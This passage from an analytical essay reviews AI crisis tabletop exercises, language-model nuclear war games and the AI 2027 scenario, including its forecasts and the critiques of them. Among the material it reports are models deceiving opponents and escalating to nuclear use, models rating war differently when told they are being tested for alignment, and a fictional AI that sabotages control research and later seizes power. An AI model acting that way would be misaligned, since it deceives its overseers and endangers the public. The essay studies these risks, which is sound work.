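RAND used the same format on a larger scale for an exercise called Viral Uplift. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, an accident involving AI started a global pandemic while several governments and other groups raced to acquire the same capability. Participants gave the highest priority to better surveillance and early warning of outbreaks. They also wanted closer monitoring of who was gaining such capabilities, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence.

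They were less sure what the government should be trying to control. Recurring questions included whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. A country would prepare quite differently depending on the answers, so it is useful to debate them before a crisis. The preference for early warning is less revealing, because almost anyone would want it after being told that a pandemic had already spread around the world. Still, early warning would also help against outbreaks unrelated to AI, so the case for it doesn't depend on this scenario being likely.

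In the European exercises, criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe three sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe ran them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet.

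The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company would mean admitting a mistake and damaging a business that ministers had presented as a national asset. Ministers also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety constraints. This model was *open-weight*, meaning that anybody could download and run it. Any influence the ministers had over FlowGPT's developer was now of little use, because criminals could switch to the new model.

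The designers wrote these dilemmas into the scenario, so the exercises can't show how often governments would face them. They do give some evidence that, without an agreed threshold for when a wave of AI-assisted attacks becomes a national crisis, officials spend their time debating what they are facing instead of responding to it. The participants did this, and they concluded that governments should set such thresholds beforehand. Real ministers might be quicker, since people come to a discussion exercise to debate. But the problem is believable, because cyberattacks happen every day and no single one has to look like the start of an emergency.

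Officials also couldn't tell which systems were most exposed, because their national agencies had no baseline assessment of critical infrastructure's vulnerability. The American players said something similar about robots and power systems. Both groups also wanted independent technical experts. Since one crisis involved a rogue AI and the other involved criminals, the agreement is some evidence that these problems aren't specific to one scenario. The evidence is weaker because the same institution used the same method both times.

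One of the European findings is harder to interpret. Shamir and colleagues report that international negotiations were too slow during the crisis, but everyone in a session belonged to the same cabinet, so there were no foreign governments to negotiate with. The slowness must have come from the script or from the officials' expectations, which may well have been accurate.

### The Ottawa workshop

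Canadian officials took part in a looser exercise on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted it in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, the government department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry, spent a day discussing how AI might affect national security by 2030. Each group took a possible future as given and discussed what it would bring and what governments should do about it, rather than managing a crisis or advising a fictional president.

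Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain where the futures came from. They combined five rates of AI progress with two levels of human control (high or low) and three numbers of leading developers (many, two or one). This gives 30 combinations, from which they picked five:

- AI progress stalls, but businesses and governments keep adopting what exists.
- AI falls just short of general human ability, and nobody knows whether a sudden jump is coming.
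- Several companies, or two rival states, each control a superintelligence.
- One company or country controls the only superintelligence.
- Nobody controls it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota openly favoured extreme futures in their selection because these are harder to handle and people tend to neglect them. They included controllable superintelligence, even though they considered it highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. The five futures are therefore not the five most likely ones.

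Some of the discussion went beyond what the futures implied. The group that considered a single, American-controlled superintelligence identified nuclear confrontation as the main risk, because a rival might attack before the gap in power grew too wide. Participants thought that even a false belief that someone was about to build a superintelligence could cause such a confrontation. Players of *Intelligence Rising* also used force to stop a leader in the AI race, so the same worry came up in both a game and a discussion. However, both groups could have learned it from the same earlier writing about AI races.

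The workshop also revealed participants' assumptions. When China was the only country with superintelligence, the group identified no benefits, and some thought it would mean the end of the world. Several participants thought an American monopoly would be safer because the United States was Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, the suggestion was to hope to be on America's good side. These responses mainly show planners what Canadian officials and experts assumed in March 2025.

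In the group that discussed an uncontrolled superintelligence, participants considered destroying electronics worldwide but recognised that this would cause mass starvation and social collapse. They wanted to prepare a response, then study how to control such systems, and then, most importantly, reach international agreements so that nobody builds one. Many suspected that even extensive planning might fail, because people may be unable to imagine what such a system would do. This is a problem for any method that relies on participants to imagine an opponent's actions.

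### Why assume the worst?

In all of these exercises, the designers decided that the catastrophe, or the future that leads to it, would happen, so a session can't provide evidence that it will. Robot Insurgency was set in late 2025 or early 2026, and no worldwide attack by rogue AI agents happened in that period. That doesn't count against the exercise, since RAND never offered the date as a forecast, but officials' worry during a session isn't evidence that such an attack will happen either.

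In the 1995 exercises, RAND looked for agreement on how serious the threat from network attacks was and didn't find it. But players almost always came to see the problem as more serious during an exercise, and Molander and colleagues noticed the same change in themselves. The players may have learned about real weaknesses, or spending a few hours in a vivid disaster scenario may have made it seem more probable. The exercises don't show which explanation is right. Molander and colleagues recommended that the government carry out an immediate risk assessment, which suggests that they didn't consider the exercises to be one.

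The organisers accept this limit but argue that the exercises are still useful. Smith and colleagues think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the US government to rely mainly on policy made in advance. They think the government is more likely to act when a crisis forces it to, so it should prepare for crises. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) support the case for preparation with historical examples. The September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned a president's plans. Policymakers could see many of the forces behind these events, but mostly hadn't planned for the most difficult forms they might take.

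These examples show that failing to plan can do serious harm, but not that planning for the worst is worthwhile on average, because people looking back will remember the surprises that happened and forget the many that didn't. A government also can't prepare equally for every disaster an exercise designer might imagine.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years were only 5 per cent, the stakes would be so high that having no plan would be irresponsible. This is persuasive if the chance is around 5 per cent, but it would be much weaker at one in a million. The 5 per cent figure is an illustration and didn't come from the workshop, so someone still has to estimate the odds by other means.

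The odds matter less for a precaution that would be useful anyway. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call such measures "no regrets" policies and contrast them with "necessary bets", which mainly help in one future. A secure backup for a hospital's computers is useful against a rogue AI, a criminal gang or a flood. One Ottawa participant compared such measures to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams and deliveries.

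The bets are more difficult because they can conflict. If AI stalls, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to speed up its adoption by removing regulatory obstacles. If it comes close to human ability, they think countries may need joint limits on how much of society they automate. A government can study both policies but can't fully pursue both. Even so, Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments may have to start on both at once, because the costs of acting now are modest compared with the risks.

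Some precautions create their own dangers. In the two Robot Insurgency sessions where players worked back from the crisis, they discussed putting shutdown switches into large numbers of networked products. They raised concerns about security and civil rights, and questioned whether so many companies would cooperate. A switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot might also let an attacker do so. The value of such a switch depends partly on how likely the robot attack is, which the exercise leaves out.

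Rich Girven, who helped write the Viral Uplift report, defends the exercises as a source of "structured feedback" in a field that is still largely speculative. He borrows the idea from cybernetics, the study of how systems use information about their own results to correct themselves. Players get feedback on their reasoning from colleagues who object and from a second turn that exposes what they missed. But the designers of a "Day After" exercise decide what happens in it, so the feedback doesn't come from real events.

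### Have the exercises changed anything?

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports having run hundreds of these simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners. But no published account of the AI exercises seems to identify a plan or policy that changed because of one. Smith and colleagues list capabilities and plans that the government could develop, but they don't report that anyone has started on them.

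The exercises could have had effects that are not public. Emergency plans are often secret, and an official who raises a question at work after an exercise may not remember where it came from. The organisers also have access to people who could act. A British government institute was a partner in the European sessions, and the Privy Council Office works directly for Canada's prime minister. But this access doesn't show that the exercises influenced anyone, and organisations that run them have an obvious reason to publicise any success.

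In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a crisis simulation at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Players represented American agencies and foreign governments, and received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. The design assumed less than RAND's because the players had to consider whether the disaster was real. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one player, Peter Huang, as saying, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". It also seemed impossible to him to write one that covered every threat. The institute said it would use the results in its next phase of research.

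RAND's next step is to repeat Robot Insurgency with some of the capabilities its players asked for. One group might be able to identify the attacker quickly, and another might face the same attack with better-protected infrastructure. If the players gave much the same advice as before, the government would have less reason to spend money on those capabilities. If their advice changed, RAND would know that the capability mattered to the decision, but it would still have to find out whether anyone could build it.

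## What is learned when AI models play the roles?

RAND needed 50 people to play its robot scenario four times. Playing it a hundred more times with one condition changed would take more officials than anyone could recruit. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can play a short game in minutes, and researchers can repeat it as often as their budget allows.

Researchers have AI models play the roles for two reasons. Some want a cheap substitute for human players, to learn how governments might behave in a crisis. Others want to learn how the model itself behaves, because armed forces have begun using AI models for analysis and advice, and that advice might push a crisis towards war. A transcript may be good evidence of how the model behaves even if it doesn't reliably show what a president would do.

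### Models in place of people

In a system called Snow Globe, AI models can do every job in an open-ended war game. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes a test in which two fictional nuclear-armed countries dispute a province. A model plays each country's leader, and another adjudicates. Hogan and Brennen told "dove" leaders to avoid war at all costs and "hawk" leaders to put national goals first, even if that meant starting a war. In 20 games per pairing, armed conflict broke out once with two doves, four times with a dove and a hawk, and 14 times with two hawks.

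Hogan and Brennen think this shows that repeated games can reveal how leaders' personalities affect outcomes, though they warn against relying heavily on the raw probabilities. But they had told the models playing hawks that war was acceptable, so the result mainly shows that the models followed instructions. The adjudicating model also sometimes repeated itself or invented plans that no player had proposed. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, objects that in such games a model's language determines both what an actor attempts and what happens next. He thinks nobody should base policy on such games without a safety case, a documented argument that others can check.

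A model can also play against people. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. In each of five turns, the model had to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation before making a single national decision. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia then judged its realism.

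They found that the model played Russia coherently and was good at causing trouble. When Norway tried to board the platform, Russia blocked the way with armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. These moves divided the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who were afraid of losing the public argument.

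But the experts thought this Russia was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything disproportionate, and its plans ran without the breakdowns and corruption that hamper the real Russian forces. The model also got facts wrong. For example, it offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. It seldom explained why it chose one move over another, so the players struggled to read Russia's intentions.

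Wolfe traces much of this to the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not Vladimir Putin's temperament. A better prompt might well help, but if designers make the model play Russia as sensitive to humiliation because experts believe it is, the model's angry responses will be evidence only of that belief. The exercise also had no human team playing Russia, so it can't show whether people would have been more convincing.

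In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) think that replacing the players with models defeats the purpose of a war game, which is to study human judgement under pressure. They see much of its value in how players explain their decisions afterwards. They would rather use models to write scenario material, check it for contradictions and search the notes. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that a model would capture how weird people are, even if it could mirror human decisions.

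Playing more games doesn't solve this problem. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares doing so to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. In the paper's own Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened before, apparently because the model was reciting history.

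Leo Keay makes a more modest case for AI stand-ins in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*. He ran hundreds of simulations of detailed future wars, including one over Taiwan in 2030, to explore how nuclear use might come about rather than predict it. The simulated leaders tended to resort to first use when they were about to lose a regional war, not when their state was about to fall, and the strikes usually stayed limited. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with people, but he had given the model lessons from war games, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

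### The King's College London study

Several research groups put language models into simulated crises in 2024, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated when running invented nations, often suddenly and in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a prompt or running it again could change a model's decision.

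The newer models can sustain a long contest, deceiving opponents and exploiting their own reputations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. But his game was also longer and richer than most earlier ones, and he didn't test older models in it, so it is hard to say how much of the difference from earlier results comes from the models. Newer systems have since replaced all three.

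The two states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has better technology and 1,944 warheads. The other has 347 warheads, a much larger army and a leader who likes taking risks. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory would win.

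In each turn, a model first wrote an assessment of the situation, its opponent and its own judgement. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intention, privately chose an action that didn't have to match it, and explained how the action fitted the forecast. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne recorded 90 items of data per turn, and the recorded reasoning came to about 780,000 words over the tournament. The models wrote their assessments before choosing, so these can't be excuses made up afterwards, but they may not have caused the choices.

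The models chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, with sanctions and conventional war in between. At the nuclear levels, an accident could raise an action by one to three steps, and only the side responsible would know it was an accident.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level of *tactical* nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level of threatening the enemy's cities. The paper also gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), instead applies the 95 per cent figure to threats of nuclear strikes.

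The figure for tactical use may be a little too high. Payne counts every action from "limited nuclear use" upwards, but two of the higher actions are threats, and models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. His totals also include actions that crossed a threshold because of an accident.

| Model | Games reaching tactical use | Games reaching threats against cities | Games reaching all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
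|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low. When they were higher, it went further than announced in most cases, and its opponents failed to adapt. Gemini matched its announcements only half the time and described unpredictability as an asset. It was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a lesser action that an accident escalated.

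GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. It reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident turned them into all-out war. Payne suggests that its training made it reluctant to escalate but that certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because the games with deadlines also had different stakes.

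No model ever chose any of the eight actions that gave ground, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves. Although the prompts invited the models to consider admitting to accidents, none ever did.

### How much of this came from the rules?

The scoring rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game. Threats against cities gained relatively little until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so both sides had a reason to use one. The models couldn't see the numbers attached to the actions, but they saw the results every turn. Payne calls their refusal to concede "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made it hard for them to give in, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler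 explanation is that conceding was usually a losing move in this game.

The briefings also gave players reasons to escalate. In one scenario, players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that the side that hesitated "faces total annihilation". Even the milder briefings included warnings that backing down would drive away allies or invite further challenges.

Payne responds to a related criticism, that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave as they did. He argues that a familiar setting lets them use what they know about strategy, and that each model kept its own style whichever state it played. He also notes that models with identical briefings behaved very differently. This is his best argument, and it shows that the briefings didn't determine every move. But all the games used the same scoring, so the differences between models can't show how often any of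 them would use nuclear weapons under other rules.

League and Dawson tried different rules from Payne's, letting the models describe their moves freely and, at first, set their own aims. The two nuclear-armed states found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. The states used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave one side the goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they don't claim to know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out.

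In the George Mason exercise, the prompt penalised escalation and the model made no nuclear threats. In all three exercises, the models' behaviour followed the incentives in their instructions.

Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate because of the texts they learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. The peaceful games that League and Dawson ran are evidence against training texts being the whole explanation. But a model could have learned from its training to escalate and still do so only when the game gives it a reason.

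The wording of a question matters too. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and asked eight models to recommend an action from a fixed list. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. A version of Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers. These figures aren't comparable with Payne's, because the two players in one of his games had about 30 chances between them to choose a nuclear option. When Jensen and colleagues put the same escalation question to a model five times with the options reordered, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

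*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. All of Payne's games were in English.

### From playing a leader to advising one

A model may also treat a simulated crisis as fiction. Claude justified one threat against cities partly by citing its "role as aggressor" and "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'". This reasoning looks more like following a script than judging a real emergency, but it doesn't show what Claude would do in a real one.

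Models respond to hints about why someone is asking. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when he added one sentence telling the models that this was a test of their alignment with human values, and every model's score went down. Chupilkin doesn't take this as proof of deception, but it does mean that a reassuring result from an obvious safety test, or an alarming one from an obvious game, may not carry over to a war room.

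Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis, and that models may lack it. Human war gamers face no real danger, yet the specialists in RAND's political game of the 1950s never used a nuclear weapon. A lack of fear is a serious flaw when a model stands in for a president, but it matters less when the model itself is being tested, because an AI adviser in a real crisis would have no life or country to lose.

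The bigger gap between the games and reality is that Payne's models commanded rather than advised. They acted as heads of government, but seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But he also says that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions, and will do so more as they improve. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war without commanding anything, by amplifying leaders' blind spots, flooding leaders with information and speeding up escalation.

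An AI adviser could push a crisis towards war only if it gave aggressive advice in a real crisis and officials followed that advice when they would otherwise have held back. Payne's games are indirect evidence about the advice, and records of how AI agents have behaved outside tests might add to it. The games provide no evidence about whether officials would follow the advice, because nobody in them could ignore the model or ask a general for a second opinion. Jensen and colleagues asked models questions closer to those a real adviser would face, but nobody had to decide whether to follow the answers.

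Researchers could study that decision by giving human players an AI adviser in some games and not in others. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) proposes experimental war games to study how decision-support AI might change a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson also want to study mixed teams of people and AI, including how readily the people accept the AI's answers. But the systems that governments use may be classified, so players could be testing a different adviser from the one officials would use.

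## How is a detailed written scenario made, and can it be checked?

In a war game, a player can do something the designers never thought of. Scenario writers choose every actor's moves themselves, so any surprises have to come from their own reasoning or from people who criticise their drafts. But the writers can follow events over several years, put dates and numbers on them, and publish the result so that anyone can compare it with what happens.

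*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains AI systems to help with AI research. In early 2026 the systems make its work on algorithms 50% faster. By early 2027 they can almost replace its programmers, and China steals a copy of one. Over the rest of that year the systems improve their successors until these surpass the best humans at every intellectual task. OpenBrain's staff find signs that the latest system is sabotaging research meant to keep AI under control, and a committee of people from the company and the government votes on whether to slow down.

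The story then splits into two endings, which Eli Lifland, one of the writers, describes in *50* (2026), an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. If the committee votes to keep racing, AI systems with goals of their own are running almost everything by 2030, and they kill nearly all humans with a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer design, and its AI turns out to have the goals its makers intended.

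### One period at a time

Lifland drafted most of the first version in early 2024. The writers described the period up to mid-2025, then what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the story and started again. The AI Futures Project says they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. They wrote the catastrophic ending first, then added the other branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Lifland also worried that a single ending would make the writers look more confident than they were.

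The writers had much better evidence for the early chapters than for the later ones. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the story depends on AI speeding up AI research, which would change those trends. The writers thought that year's progress could plausibly be up to five times faster or slower than they described.

The project's tabletop exercise also informed the story, although the AI Futures Project reports about 25 sessions on one page of its site and "more than a dozen" on another. More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI policy and dozens in AI technology. Finally, the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the story to make it more engaging, which probably won it many readers but did not add evidence for its claims.

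Lifland says the writers aimed to be as plausible as possible at a high level of detail. That differs from choosing the most likely event at every point. Suppose an extraordinary upheaval has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one, yet the chance of at least one over five years is about 84 per cent. The writers therefore included some unlikely events on purpose, and Lifland thinks they should probably have included more.

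The writers also had to choose goals for an advanced AI, though they had little idea what those goals would be. They wrote out several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. Lifland remembers giving it a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, so a reader who finds the AI's motives unconvincing may not disagree with the writers very much.

### Where did 2027 come from?

The writers considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to overtake humans, though their median estimates (the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of happening) were somewhat later. To explain their reasoning, they published a forecast of when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task its best engineers can, but much faster and more cheaply.

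One version of the forecast starts from measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with an 80 per cent time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds at four out of five 15-minute tasks. Time horizons had been doubling at roughly regular intervals, and the forecasters extended this growth to the point where they thought a superhuman coder would appear.

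A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal went through the code. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to a "superexponential" curve to which the forecasters had given about 40 per cent of the probability. The time horizon on this curve starts at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so the next takes 4.05 months, the one after that about 3.6, and so on. Even an endless series of these doublings takes only

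4.5 ÷ 0.10 = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Someone reran the simulation with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

titotal allowed that a curve like this can be a reasonable approximation for a short period, but the forecasters then need evidence that progress follows it. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Across six curves, each with a plausible-sounding story behind it, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

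titotal also found that a graph the writers had shared to illustrate their forecast didn't come from the model. Lifland checked it against actual runs and agreed that it wasn't representative.

The writers paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and later published a longer *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. Fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out, and a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent, which is still high for such a major event.

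They kept the accelerating curve and now thought they should have given it more weight. Their main argument was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. titotal had already dismissed this argument, doubting that a task that takes a person infinitely long means anything. The writers had also been unsure about the argument in the original forecast.

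The reply also defends modelling in general. Nobody can avoid decisions that depend on when powerful AI will arrive, such as whether to spend years at law school, and the writers think a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. This is a good reason to build the model, but it doesn't fully answer titotal's complaint that the graphs and code made a largely intuitive forecast look rigorous, especially to readers who would never open the code.

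According to Lifland, 2027 was roughly lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team started writing, so the date didn't come from the model. The work on timelines came late in the project, and the team changed little because moving the story by a year or two would have required too much rewriting. The errors titotal found therefore weaken the published case for 2027, but they don't show that the date is wrong.

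### Grading the early chapters

Because the writers had committed themselves to numbers, they could later mark their own work. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, worked out how fast each quantity had moved compared with the story. A score of 1 means that reality kept pace, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. Overall, they put progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Some of the results were:

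| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how they averaged the predictions. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75 per cent, but seven concern computing power, so they preferred to average by category. The score for time horizons also depends on the baseline. Progress was almost exactly on pace with a typical model run in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, but at 66 per cent of the pace shown on the faulty graph. In a note added in July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that newer data put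 the overall pace nearer 75 per cent.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, though they admitted that at least one was easy because it was already true when they published. Others were hard to grade. For example, the story has no AI misbehaviour in 2025 as extreme as some incidents of 2023 and 2024, but then a chatbot started calling itself "MechaHitler". They weren't sure whether this counted against them, because they had excluded behaviour that users provoked, and users had provoked some of the chatbot's behaviour.

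Lifland and Kokotajlo used the pace to calculate new dates. *AI 2027* came out about 21 months before the start of 2027, the year in which its scenario has AI go from fully automating programming to superintelligence. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32, so the period of rapid change would begin in late 2027. The 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 become about 51, so the period would end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

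This is a sensible way to update a forecast, but it treats the ratio between the story's pace and the real one as fixed. The story's central claim is that AI will speed up research more and more. If that is right, a ratio measured in 2025 may be of little use for predicting the pace in 2027.

An independent tally of 53 predictions from the scenario had similar results. Its compiler rated 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. The compiler found that most predictions about AI's capabilities were running late, while several about security and government had come true early. For example, a model found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before one does in the story. Only four predictions of any kind count as behind, so many of the late capability predictions must be in the "emerging" group, which makes the tally less favourable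 than it first looks.

### The November 2026 update

The writers' forecasts have moved back and forth by years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the model titotal had criticised, put full automation of coding about three to five years later. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed the dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). But they conceded that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because people who disagree about the accelerating curve can reach vastly different predictions. This was much of what titotal had said a year earlier.

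Less than three months later, the forecasts changed sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR was right, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance.

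All of them now expected an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Before this, Kokotajlo had expected such an AI soonest, and even he had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

METR's report is more direct evidence for the scenario than a test score, because it addresses whether AI speeds up AI research. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged AI's contribution to research, the most important quantity in the scenario, to be behind schedule, so it went from behind schedule to ahead of schedule within nine months.

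The estimate is still uncertain. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and found that a combined benchmark score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave figures from 1.1 times, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times. The public version of METR's report leaves out the detailed evidence that growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.

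### What the grades leave untested

Everything graded so far happens before the committee's vote, in the part of the story that both endings share. A perfect score for 2025 and 2026 would therefore fit extinction and a good outcome equally well. It would make the setting of the catastrophe more believable, because it would show that the writers understood how quickly AI was improving. But people who forecast computing power well may have no special insight into how a committee votes under pressure or what an AI would do with control of the economy.

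The writers also gave the least thought to the later steps. When the interviewer asked why the AI waits about two years after becoming superintelligent before taking over, Lifland said that they hadn't thought much about the exact timing. He puts the chance that an AI with the wrong goals would kill all humans below 50 per cent, because keeping them alive would take few of its resources. Many of his co-authors put the chance close to 50 per cent when they wrote the story, so the writers didn't think the earlier steps made the final one nearly certain.

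A scenario writer's past record can help a little in judging a scenario. In a 2021 forecast of the years to 2026, Kokotajlo anticipated American controls on chip exports to China and training runs costing $100 million. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecast was also wrong about many things. The forecast is good evidence that he foresees AI developments better than most people, but it is only one forecast, and nothing in it was as far from ordinary experience as an AI takeover.

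People who disagree with a scenario can also check it by writing a rival one, because they then have to say where the story would go differently. The *AI 2027* project offered $2,500 for good rival scenarios, and titotal wrote one called "Slopworld". Lifland was disappointed that so few people wrote high-quality responses, given how much attention *AI 2027* received.

### Sets of scenarios

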